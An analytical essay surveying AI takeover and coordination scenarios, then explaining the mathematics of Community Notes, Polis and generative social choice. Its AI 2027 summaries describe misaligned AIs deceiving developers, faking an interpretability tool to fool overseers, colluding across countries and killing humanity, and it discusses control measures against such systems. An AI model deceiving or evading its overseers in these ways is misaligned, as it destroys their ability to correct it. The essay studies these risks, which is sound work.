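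Tang and plex came closest to agreement on the possibility of stopping. Tang said that if it proved impossible to build more powerful AI safely, a well-coordinated humanity would refuse to take the next step, and considered that a good outcome. plex called it a win condition, though a very ambitious one. After the conversation, plex still expected that strong AI agents would require a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability. But plex endorsed Tang's work as among the most useful approaches, because better coordination could make people much more likely to find such a theory or a way to do without one.

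## Scenarios of a dominating AI, and what the alternative assumes

Several writers have worked out, often year by year, how a single AI system or its owner could come to decide for everyone. A few have done the same for futures in which that does not happen. Each scenario has a point where people either lose or keep the power to decide, and those points show what has to go right on the cooperative path.

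### What a scenario can show

To write a scenario, a writer has to say who acts next and why the others let it happen. A proposal for an arms treaty may sound complete until the writer has to describe what happens when an inspector finds undeclared weapons. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind two of the scenarios below, calls this test "scenario scrutiny". Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed the method on a Lawfare podcast. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the group thinks most AI policy proposals fail the test of writing a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed.

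A coherent scenario can still be unlikely. If it has 20 steps, and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all of them happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to check and less likely to come true exactly as written, although readers often find detailed scenarios more believable.

The following probabilities are personal judgments. According to Hamamoto, members of the AI Futures Project gave their own recommended path, called Plan A, a 3 to 15 percent chance, and a race at nearly full speed a 25 to 50 percent chance. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, report 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", a broader category that should be more likely.

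Another approach is to write several scenarios and look for policies that work in most of them. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* sorts its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and by whether one actor or many control advanced AI. These are separate questions, since progress could be fast with a dozen developers close together at the front. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a future called Take-Off, in which misaligned systems pose severe risks and developers neglect safety because they are racing. Officials can test their plans against Take-Off even if they don't think it is likely.

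### Domination through a lead that nobody can close

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described the classic route to a singleton, in which one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. He argued that whether this happens depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time the transition to superintelligence takes. If the nearest rival is six months behind and an AI system needs three months to improve itself from human level to far beyond it, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If the transition instead takes five years, several projects go through it together, and none may ever be far enough ahead to dominate.

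A leader with such an advantage could stop its rivals and become a singleton. The AI, rather than people, would then make the decisions if the developers had lost control of it. Bostrom also considers why a leader might hold back, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons, and argues that an AI would have fewer of the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain governments.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes this route in a detailed story with two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, discovers signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, has been deceiving it. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only a few months behind, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep racing or slow down.

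In the race ending, the committee continues, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 at first gains power by earning trust. It learns what evidence would reassure the committee and produces it, including a fake tool for reading its thoughts that passes every test but falsely reports that those thoughts are harmless. Within months it advises most senior American officials. It then persuades the military that China is building terrible weapons, while DeepCent's system does the same in Beijing, and the two AIs privately agree to support each other against the humans.

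The arms race ends in 2029 with a treaty. Both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which is meant to help both nations flourish. But the treaty is a compromise only between the two misaligned AIs. Consensus-1 inherits their goals and has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone because people are in the way of its factories.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to reassess. Researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4, question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build a series of more transparent systems, ending with Safer-4, a superintelligence that follows the committee's orders. DeepCent's system is still misaligned. It contacts Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge, and the two bargain over the resources of space according to their relative power. They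 also design Consensus-1, a system that must enforce their treaty despite any later orders or retraining. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, while the Chinese government is told only about a decoy treaty. By around 2030, a drone-assisted coup has ended Communist rule in China, and countries are joining a world government that the United States plainly controls.

The two versions of Consensus-1 are the most useful part of the story for the cooperative-AI thesis. Both work as coordination tools because they let parties that don't trust each other make credible promises, which people have wanted from treaties for centuries. The outcome depends on who is really making the bargain. No human is a party to it in the first ending, while in the second a few Americans are, and most of humanity lives well under terms it had no part in setting.

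### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence even if no AI ever deceived anyone. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because these systems need people to run them, which gives workers and citizens leverage.

AI weakens this dependence in steps:

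1. An organization finds that AI does a job better or more cheaply than people do, and replaces them.
2. The organization then needs people less, and so has less reason to care whether they are content.
3. The loss spreads. A company with few workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it, and a government that collects most of its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to voters.
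4. People who object have fewer means of resisting than they had at the start, and each further step still looks sensible by itself.

By the end of this scenario, no single person or AI system has taken over. Each AI system could be obeying a manager who is trying to keep up with other managers.

The happier ending of *AI 2027* includes a version of this process. After 2029, AI and robots are on course to do almost all the work, and the scenario compares the United States to a poor country with giant oil fields, where nearly all government revenue comes from one industry. Technically successful alignment thus leads to a society whose rulers hardly need its citizens, who receive a generous basic income because those rulers choose to pay it.

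### Plan A: a negotiated delay

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation that describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year."

The plan regulates computer chips, because large data centers are hard to hide and software is easy to copy. According to Hamamoto's account of the text, in 2029 companies declare their large purchases and sales of chips, each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and all new training pauses. By the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power. Most other countries then join.

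Development restarts in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo explained to Rodriguez and Cox. Companies avoid sudden bursts of self-improvement, publish almost all of their AI research, and let others catch up with the leaders. Governments keep the progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses they can destroy the data centers built since it began and return to roughly where they started. Each country regulates its own companies and the others check, with no global regulator. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the openness as a way to find out which practices are dangerous and stop them, so the rules would not have to be right from the start.

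Coordination tools have two roles in the plan. Monitoring devices in data centers let countries that distrust each other verify the deal, and AI forecasters advise voters, politicians and journalists on the likely effects of policies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says these forecasters are meant to explain where the political will for so many good decisions comes from. Accurate forecasts may not be enough to create that will, because a legislator who learns that a policy will help the country may still vote against it if it will hurt a donor.

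Around 2035, AI capabilities stop rising at the level of top human experts for several years, while a huge number of AI researchers work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centers. In about 2040, governments become very sure the systems are aligned and give AI final say over what Astral Codex Ten calls the sovereignty layer. Elected and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them.

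This ending is awkward for the cooperative-AI thesis because when an AI refuses a president's order to launch, its decision overrides everyone else's, as a dominating AI's would, if only on a narrow set of questions. Hamamoto adds that people in the scenario could no longer shut all the systems down if they wanted to. Plan A therefore supports the thesis for the 2030s, when inspection and agreement keep any one actor from dominating. After that, it relies on aligned AI with entrenched powers.

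The plan could also fail earlier by concentrating power in governments. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government would probably take over the AI companies if it believed superintelligence was coming and would be very dangerous. That would leave one or two national projects instead of the dozens of competing developers in the plan.

### Tool AI and d/acc

The Foresight Institute's two pathways, both written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, avoid a handover. In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful systems with little agency, which assist with tasks but do not pursue goals independently. A medical research team, for example, would use one AI to predict how proteins fold and another to search the literature, then decide for itself which drug to test. The institute suggests that such tools could provide many of the benefits people expect from artificial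 general intelligence.

The other pathway is d/acc (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration). Here people speed up technology selectively, favoring whatever helps communities protect themselves and work together. Coordination technologies drive progress in science, government and infrastructure. Many institutions make the decisions, and none depends on a single provider. Of the scenarios, this is closest to what Audrey Tang and other supporters of the thesis want.

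Both pathways leave people in charge as long as their main assumptions hold. Tool AI assumes that developers will forgo agents. But customers pay for agents so that they can delegate work, and coding agents had spread quickly by early 2026. The d/acc pathway assumes that defense can keep up with attack and that no group gets too far ahead. The institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to write forecasting questions about milestones in both pathways. This is a sensible way to estimate the probability of each step.

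| Scenario | Who decides at the end | What gave them that power | Whether people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton through a decisive strategic advantage | One AI system, or the people who control it | A lead that no rival could close | Only if whoever controls the system agreed |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Consensus-1, serving two misaligned AIs | Officials' trust, then factories and weapons | No |
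| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A small committee, within a treaty enforced by Consensus-1 | An obedient superintelligence and half the world's AI computing power | The committee could change most things, and other people very little |
| Gradual disempowerment | Organizations run mostly by AI | Many separate decisions to replace people | In principle, but with more difficulty at each step |
| Plan A | Governments on policy, aligned AI on the use of ultimate force | A verified agreement, then a deliberate handover | Yes, until about 2040 |
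| d/acc | Many communities and institutions | Defensive and coordination technology that they control | Yes, if no group gets far ahead |
| Tool AI | The people who use the tools | Limits on how far AI acts independently | Yes, while the limits hold |

### Seven conditions for the cooperative path

Judging by where people lose control in these stories, seven things would have to be true for coordination tools to make a dominating AI unnecessary or avoidable.

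1. **The tools mature in time.** In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have regained control. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to have ready. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, which leaves little slack. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* offers some hope, because automated research should let anyone with enough computing power build strong tools for finding out what is true, and build them quickly. Someone would still have to spend that power on them while it could make a difference.

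2. **Human judgment stays the deciding input, and its supply keeps up.** Before the release of Safer-4, the safety team in the slowdown ending has to approve a case written mostly by AI, and its members cannot follow the research. They remain formally in charge. The same thing could happen in a less dramatic setting. If an agency's staff can properly review 5,000 decisions a day and its AI proposes 50,000, people judge one in ten, and the AI in effect makes the other nine. Community Notes depends on a limited supply of volunteer ratings in a similar way.

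3. **Institutions that keep people in charge are not outcompeted.** Some officials in the race ending refuse to use Agent-5. Colleagues call them luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who take its advice outperform them. Gradual disempowerment is the same process spread over a whole society.

4. **The tools resist manipulation, and no single owner can capture them.** Agent-5's fake thought-reading tool is an example of manipulation by an AI. The slowdown ending has an example of capture by an owner, when OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. Millions of people then consult an adviser that is biased on the question of who should control it.

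5. **Access is wide.** During the 2028 election in the slowdown ending, the committee decides how much help from Safer-3 each party may have. It chooses equal access for the two major parties, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise talk to the press. An election should not depend on that. Plan A tries to solve the problem by letting many companies reach the frontier, but wide access to research also helps anyone running a hidden project, so this condition can conflict with security.

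6. **The AI components are trustworthy.** An AI that drafts a treaty, summarizes public opinion or certifies another system can fail in ways that its users don't notice. In the race ending, governments inspect the replacement of their chips under international monitoring, and every inspection is accurate. They have verified that the chips run Consensus-1, but not what Consensus-1 wants.

7. **Agreements bind those who hold power.** Early in the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and most Americans favor negotiating. OpenBrain's executives ask the president why they should stop while they are winning, and the race continues. People had reached agreement but could not make anyone act on it. Plan A's answer is that China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that a country that breaks the deal can expect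 to lose its hardware.

The conditions do not all have to hold perfectly. A society could survive some manipulation if people could detect and correct it. But meeting one condition well does not make up for the complete failure of another. Wide access to honest, well-tested tools would have changed little for the Americans who wanted a pause, because their president was free to ignore them.

### Whether competition pushes people out

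The third condition faces the most general threat, since it could fail without a villain or a technical accident. The case against it can be put as follows:

1. Companies, armies and governments compete, and those that achieve more with the same resources gain ground.
2. Once AI decides better and much faster than people, waiting for human approval costs time and adds little that competition rewards.
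3. Organizations that keep people in charge therefore lose ground to those that do not.
4. A law could impose the same cost on every company in a country, but countries compete too, and no higher authority can impose it on all of them.

Experiments can test the second premise by comparing people working with AI to AI alone. If people add something, the argument fails for those tasks, at least until the next generation of models.

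If the premises hold, small differences in growth can leave one country at another's mercy. Astral Codex Ten describes two countries in the AI economy of the 2030s, one growing by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent. If they start at the same size, after ten years the first is (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine times, as large as the second. The slower country's only handicap might be that its officials insist on understanding major decisions before approving them. It would be enormously richer in absolute terms, but its neighbor could still dominate it.

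One reply is that being trusted also helps groups compete. A bank that can show who approved a loan, and why, may attract more business than one that cannot, and countries may prefer allies whose promises they can check. On this view, honesty and accountability survive partly because they help groups cooperate. The point is fair, but it supports keeping whatever makes a partner reliable, human or not. If an AI's records become easier to verify than a human official's motives, partners may come to prefer the AI.

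A second reply is that a country does not need to match its rival if defense is cheaper than attack. Suppose an attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender to win. The slower-growing country above is then safe until its neighbor is three times its size, which takes about five years at those growth rates. Defensive technology of the kind that d/acc favors can thus protect a country for a time, but not indefinitely if its rival keeps growing faster.

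The best reply rejects the fourth premise. Competitors sometimes accept a common limit without a higher authority, provided that each can see the others complying and can punish them if they stop. Advanced AI is a fairly promising case because so few countries control the chips. In Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox, nations cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting and trading permits for computing power. Under the cap, a government can take an extra month to consult its citizens without falling behind as a result. Factories within one country already compete on similar terms, since none can undercut the others by employing children when the law forbids them all from doing so.

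This reply works in principle, but it makes the third condition depend on the first and the seventh. The leading powers have to reach a binding agreement before any of them is so far ahead that it sees no reason to sign, and while their citizens still have enough influence to demand one. Gradual disempowerment erodes that influence. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Since Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, he expects this to slow both. Without such an agreement, competition would probably push people out of most important decisions, and better tools for deliberation would not prevent it.

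### Whether the cooperative path still needs technical alignment

The cooperative path depends on technical alignment, but it can change when people need alignment and how much time they have to achieve it. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, and volunteers can rate a correction to a post, without aligned AI. But a government that asks an AI to negotiate for it, or to explain what its citizens want, needs a system that is aligned at the level of ability those tasks require. The most ambitious coordination tools use the most capable AI, so the need for alignment grows as the tools improve.

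An agreement can postpone the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause in Plan A can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment. Astral Codex Ten, however, argues for finishing within a decade or two, partly because arms treaties tend to collapse and partly because chips and algorithms keep improving. A dangerous system may eventually need only as much computing power as a university department has, and inspectors could not find every set of computers that size. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid 1.5 percent of its chips, a secret project would need somewhat more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage. Raymond Douglas's suggestion that a well-coordinated society could put off alignment for as long as it liked is therefore too optimistic, unless that society also accepted increasingly strict control over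 ordinary computing.

The postponement could still be very valuable. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough to solve alignment. He thinks even a decade might be too short for human researchers alone, but perhaps not if a billion trustworthy AI researchers helped them. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, another member of the group, estimated a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempted Plan A, and a 25 percent chance if it raced. Lifland has very little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better.

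Until researchers solve alignment, Plan A relies on control, which means using systems that may be misaligned under conditions where they can do little damage. Guards search visitors for storage devices, network connections are too slow to copy a model out, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior. These precautions suit an AI that proves theorems in a sealed building much better than an AI mediator or political adviser, which can't be isolated from people because its job is to influence what they think.

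People could ask separate copies of an AI for advice and compare the answers, which is how the researchers in the slowdown ending exposed Agent-4. That worked because the copies could not agree on their answers in advance. It would be less reliable with systems that had learned to coordinate without talking, and in the race ending even AIs from rival countries found a way to work together.

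## How bridging works: the mathematics and its limits

A tool that leaves decisions to people still has to combine their judgments, and when thousands of judgments conflict, the method of combining them largely determines the outcome. Community Notes combines them with a short formula. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, then working at Twitter, introduced the formula in *Birdwatch* (2022) after trying several families of algorithms on the programme's early ratings.

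### The Community Notes formula

The system turns each rating into a number: 1 for "Helpful", 0.5 for "Somewhat Helpful" and 0 for "Not Helpful". For any rater u and note n, the model then predicts the rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u, the rater intercept, is the leniency of one rater.
- f_u and f_n, the rater factor and the note factor, are positions on a single line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, negative when they are on opposite sides, and close to zero when either is near the middle.
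- i_n, the note intercept, is the helpfulness that the other terms do not explain.

A computer fits the model to the ratings without information about which raters are conservative or what a note is about. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's predictions with the actual ratings, adjusts every value slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together on the line. The signs are arbitrary, so +0.7 could be the left in one run and the right in another.

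The computer looks for the values that minimize this total:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts, including μ) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The last two terms are penalties, which keep a handful of ratings from producing extreme values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so explaining a rating by viewpoint adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's quality. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refits the model to X's public data and uses the same penalties to match X's open-source code.

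The penalties explain why one-sided support does so little for a note. Suppose that μ is 0.30, that everyone who rated a note sits at +0.7 on the line, and that they all called it helpful. The note's intercept and factor then have to account for the remaining 0.70. An intercept of 0.70 and a factor of zero would fit the ratings, with a penalty of 0.15 × 0.70² = 0.074. An intercept of 0.20 and a factor of 0.71 would fit them just as well, since 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.71 is also about 0.70, but the penalty would be only 0.021. The fit therefore settles near an intercept of 0.20. If the other values stay the same, a thousand more helpful ratings from that side would hardly change it.

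Helpful status depends mainly on the note intercept. In 2022, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to become "Helpful", and a note at −0.08 or below became "Not Helpful". *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the later code also uses 0.40 as the basic threshold and requires a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

### A worked example

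Take a crowd in which 90 percent of raters sit at +0.7 and 10 percent at −0.7. Let μ be 0.30 and let every rater be equally lenient, so that all the rater intercepts are zero. Two notes compete for display:

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept, i_n | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Note factor, f_n | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Predicted rating in the larger camp | 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.42 = 0.87 | 0.30 + 0.42 + 0.035 = 0.755 |
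| Predicted rating in the smaller camp | 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.42 = 0.03 | 0.30 + 0.42 − 0.035 = 0.685 |
| Plain average over the crowd | 0.786 | 0.748 |
| Intercept of at least 0.40? | No | Yes |

The partisan note has the higher plain average because 90 percent of raters belong to the camp that favors it. The intercept removes that advantage. If the two camps are equally far from the middle and there are enough ratings to make the penalties negligible, the intercept equals the midpoint between the camps' average ratings, minus μ. For the partisan note this is (0.87 + 0.03) ÷ 2 − 0.30 = 0.15, and for the bridging note it is (0.755 + 0.685) ÷ 2 − 0.30 = 0.42. The calculation does not include the size of each camp, so the 10 percent count as much as the 90 percent.

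In its basic form, the rule can display a note that most of one side rejects. The midpoint in this example has to reach 0.70. If everyone in one camp calls a note helpful, an average of 0.40 in the other camp is enough, which could mean that 60 percent of that camp marked it "Not Helpful".

Real raters are spread along the line, and many have rated too little for the model to place them. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the penalty on factors keeps a new rater close to zero, where a neutral person would be. Ratings from the middle of the line count almost entirely toward the note intercept. In the example above, a note that five raters at exactly zero all called helpful would have an intercept of about 0.68, even if all five were new raters from the same camp.

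This is one reason X adds filters to the formula. The 2022 version ignored raters with fewer than ten ratings. It then fitted the model once, gave the notes provisional verdicts, and dropped any rater whose early ratings matched those verdicts less than 66 percent of the time. Together with a similar test for note writers, this removed about half of the raters before the final fit.

X has since added more rules. One sets a higher threshold for a note if "Incorrect" ratings are surprisingly common among raters who were unlikely to give them, according to Community Notes (2025). Another rejects notes that raters on both sides dislike, if at least three on each side have rated them. X also runs several copies of the model on different subsets of the data, such as regions where the programme is well established or notes on a single topic.

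Some evidence suggests that bridging selects better notes than requiring a large majority does. Twitter's earlier rule displayed a note when at least 84 percent of its raters found it helpful. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users potentially misleading posts, with or without a note. People who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41 percent less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans rated the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about 3 points. Twitter used the same survey to choose its algorithm, so the results probably overstate the chosen algorithm's advantage. The reduction was about 26 percent in a new survey in April 2022, which also included lower-scoring notes.

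### Polis and group-informed consensus

Polis, which several governments have used in public consultations, applies the same idea to opinions. Participants can agree, disagree or pass on each statement. The software estimates the approval rate in each group of people who vote alike and multiplies the rates together:

approval rate in a group = (number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

group-informed consensus = rate in group 1 × rate in group 2 × …

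The added 1 and 2 pull the rate toward one half when a group has cast few votes, so a single vote cannot produce a rate of zero or 100 percent.

Suppose Polis finds one group of 80 people and another of 20. In the large group 76 people agree with statement A, and in the small one 4 do. For statement B, the numbers are 56 and 14. Statement A has more support overall, by 80 people to 70, but it scores (77 ÷ 82) × (5 ÷ 22), or about 0.21, while statement B scores (57 ÷ 82) × (15 ÷ 22), or about 0.47.

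Multiplying two groups' approval rates favors even support more than taking their midpoint does. Rates of 100 and 40 percent have the same midpoint as two rates of 70 percent, but their product is 0.40 instead of 0.49. With more groups, very low approval from one group can give a statement a low score even if all the others approve of it.

The result therefore depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it had not separated the 20 people from the 80, statement A would have ranked first. Wojcik and colleagues avoided this problem in Community Notes by placing raters on a continuous line, which doesn't require distinct groups. Polis has the advantage that people can see the groups, which need not fall along one line.

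Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, give a more general account. They define a bridging system as one that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. It can be a social media feed, software such as Polis that collects responses from many people, or a discussion led by a human facilitator. In their view, all of these allocate attention. A feed determines which posts people see, and a facilitator decides whose point the group takes up next. Many feeds favor whatever provokes the most reactions, which can reward people for being divisive. A bridging system would instead reward them for getting through to people they disagree with. Ovadya and Thorburn want to make conflict more productive, not abolish it.

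Their definition is about how people come to regard each other, but the formulas measure only what people approve of. A video of a rescued puppy would get a high bridging score in most feeds without helping anyone understand an opponent. In a Polis conversation, "Children deserve good schools" will probably score higher than any statement about who should pay for them.

### A set of statements instead of one

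Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, deal with this by selecting several statements that together represent a population. Suppose they want five statements for 100 people. Each statement then represents 20 people, and the procedure works in rounds:

1. A language model writes the statement that makes the 20th most satisfied person as satisfied as possible.
2. The 20 people who like it best take it as their statement and leave the pool.
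3. The model does the same for the remaining 80 people, then for 60, until everyone has a statement.

The procedure guarantees balanced justified representation, which protects any 20 people with enough in common. If all 20 would give some statement a certain rating or higher, at least one of them ends up with a statement that they rate at least that highly.

The proof starts with 20 people who would all rate statement X at 4 out of 5 or better. All 20 were still in the pool at the start of the round in which the first of them left, so X was available and its 20th-highest rating in the pool was at least 4. The statement the model wrote in that round must have a 20th-highest rating at least as high. Everyone who left in that round, including the first of the 20, therefore rates their statement at 4 or better, so the process cannot have left all 20 with statements they rate below 4.

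The procedure of Fish and colleagues gives a very different result from bridging when opinion is split. Suppose 60 people rate one view at 5 and its opposite at 1, the other 40 do the reverse, and all 100 would rate a vague compromise at 3. Bridging favors the compromise. The procedure produces three statements of the first view and two of the second, from which a legislator can learn much more about what people think.

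The guarantee assumes that the language model finds the best statement in each round and correctly predicts how each person would rate it, which real models can do only approximately. It also does not protect a group of 15 when each statement represents 20 people. In a trial with 100 US residents on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, 84 felt excellently or exceptionally represented by the five statements. But they were judging how well the statements described their opinions, and five statements that contradict each other give no clear guidance on what to do.

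### Agreement and truth

None of these formulas contains a term for truth. Goyal and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for the quality of a note, so they have to judge an algorithm by its internal consistency and its performance in use.

With the values from the worked example, a false note that fits a belief both camps share might get an average rating of 0.90 from each. Its intercept would be 0.60, and X would display it. An accurate note with an average rating of 0.95 from one camp and 0.10 from the other would have an intercept of only 0.225, and X would not display it.

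Jay Baxter argues that skeptical raters will check a note's sources, but only a comparison with independent fact-checks can test this. The Birdwatch surveys do not settle the question. Wojcik and colleagues called a note "objectively informative" if it improved readers' understanding, but they measured this by whether readers became less likely to agree with the post. A persuasive but wrong note could also reduce agreement.

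Goyal and colleagues propose giving some raters more influence than others. Their model replaces i_n with ρ_u · i_n, where ρ_u measures how closely a rater's judgments follow the estimated quality of notes after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. Raters who call everything helpful or always vote with the same camp get a low ρ_u. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, this model needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the existing model.

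That would help a system that depends on scarce human ratings. But nobody knows the notes' true quality, so "accuracy" here has to mean closeness to what the model would estimate from more ratings. The new weights also give more influence to raters who agree with the eventual consensus, so a rater who was right while both camps were wrong would lose influence.

### Why disputed notes stay hidden

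Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that this kind of bridging rule must leave polarizing content largely uncorrected, and their data on elections support this.

The arithmetic supports them. If one camp in the worked example unanimously approves of a note and the other averages 0.39, the intercept is 0.395 and X does not display the note. More approvals from the first camp cannot help, because its average is already at the maximum. Each camp can in effect veto a note, even an accurate one about its own candidate. The note then keeps the label "Needs More Ratings", although more ratings of the same kind would make no difference. Someone reading the post sees no note, and cannot tell whether nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, or the camps disagreed.

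X could lower the intercept threshold, but at 0.20 it would no longer exclude a note that one camp unanimously liked and the other unanimously rejected, since (1 + 0) ÷ 2 − 0.30 = 0.20. Only the separate limit on the note factor would keep that note off the site. A better way to get more notes displayed is to write them more carefully. If the other camp objects to a sarcastic phrase or a partisan source, a new draft may win it over, and AI note writers can produce new drafts easily. Better wording will not help much if that camp objects to the fact itself.

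Notes can also stay hidden because the model has too little data. Truong and colleagues tested X's code on simulated raters who were all honest and behaved as the formula assumes. When 2,000 raters each judged all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm published all but 1.3 percent of the helpful ones. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with a realistic pattern of ratings, in which fewer than 1 percent of possible rater-note pairs had a rating. The algorithm left more than 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished in every condition they tried. The quality of the notes also varied more in the larger simulation, so the shortage of ratings may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that many good notes would stay hidden even if nobody rated them unfairly.

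### Whether one dimension is enough

The formula represents all disagreement along one dimension. Wojcik and colleagues chose a single dimension in 2022 because a second added little to the predictions and their dataset was small. They expected to add more dimensions as the programme grew, but X's models still use one.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether that is enough, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. They interpreted the main line as left against right and found a second, largely independent line, which they interpreted as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on this second line.

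A model with more dimensions always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well, so they tested how well each model predicted ratings they had held back, using a smaller, later release of X's data. A second dimension reduced the error by 6.0 percent, and a third by only another 0.3 percent. When they randomly shuffled the ratings, a second dimension did not improve the predictions. They also estimated raters' positions from their ratings of notes on eight other topics, then predicted how the same people would rate notes on COVID and Ukraine. On both topics, the second dimension improved the predictions more than the first did.

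This is good evidence that a second dimension exists, but weaker evidence of what it is. Andreou and Sirivianos had no direct measure of anyone's trust in institutions, so they could not show that the dimension that carried over between topics was the one they had named. Part of it may reflect differences between regions or languages.

Among notes that barely divide raters politically and have at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5 percent of those near the middle of the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from the middle. These notes have low intercepts in the two-dimensional model as well, so the present rule would not publish them even if X adopted that model. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore do not conclude that X is suppressing good notes because its model lacks a dimension.

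Suppose, for example, that people who trust institutions give a vaccine note an average rating of 0.90 and people who distrust them give it 0.20, whether they are on the left or the right. If each political camp is evenly divided on trust, both camps average 0.55, and with μ at 0.30 the intercept is 0.25. A one-dimensional model represents this as a note that everybody finds mediocre, although hardly anyone does. A two-dimensional model would show that the note has strong supporters and strong opponents, but the note's intercept would still be 0.25.

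The extra dimension matters more when the raters are unevenly split. If 80 percent of each political camp trust institutions, the average rating in both camps is 0.76, and the one-dimensional intercept rises to 0.46. X would display the note as an example of agreement across divides, even though nearly everyone who distrusts institutions objects to it. A two-dimensional model would weigh the two attitudes equally and leave the intercept at 0.25. On any division that the model leaves out, the larger side outvotes the smaller one. In the real data, the average intercepts of politically neutral notes were similar in both models, so this effect may be small on X now.

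Goyal and colleagues give two reasons for keeping one dimension. A typical rater has judged fewer than 1 percent of all notes, so placing that person on any further dimension would rely on very little data and might mostly add noise. They also cite research on the US Congress, where one dimension explains over 83 percent of the variation in votes. Andreou and Sirivianos respond to the comparison with Congress by citing research that strongly polarized parties can make votes line up on one dimension even when legislators disagree about several things. Their test on held-back ratings partly addresses the concern about noise, at least for a dataset as large as X's.

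More reassuringly, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the model's single line matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. They compared the line with independent estimates of political positions, and the match held even after they accounted for attitudes toward elites and institutions. This is compatible with *Two Fault Lines*, because the main divide need not be the only one.

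If X added a dimension, it would still have to decide how to use it. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present rule and leave more posts without a note. If agreement across either divide were enough, X could display the vaccine note that people who distrust institutions reject, but it could also display notes that left and right disagree on, as long as people with different levels of trust agreed on them.

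## Controlled experiments on AI mediation and on people working with AI

A bridging formula chooses among existing statements, so it has nothing to display if nobody has written one that both sides accept. An AI mediator can keep writing new versions until both sides accept one. Researchers have tested AI mediators and facilitators in controlled experiments. Google DeepMind published the best-known one in 2024.

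### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They named their mediator after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Participants usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to each other. Each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

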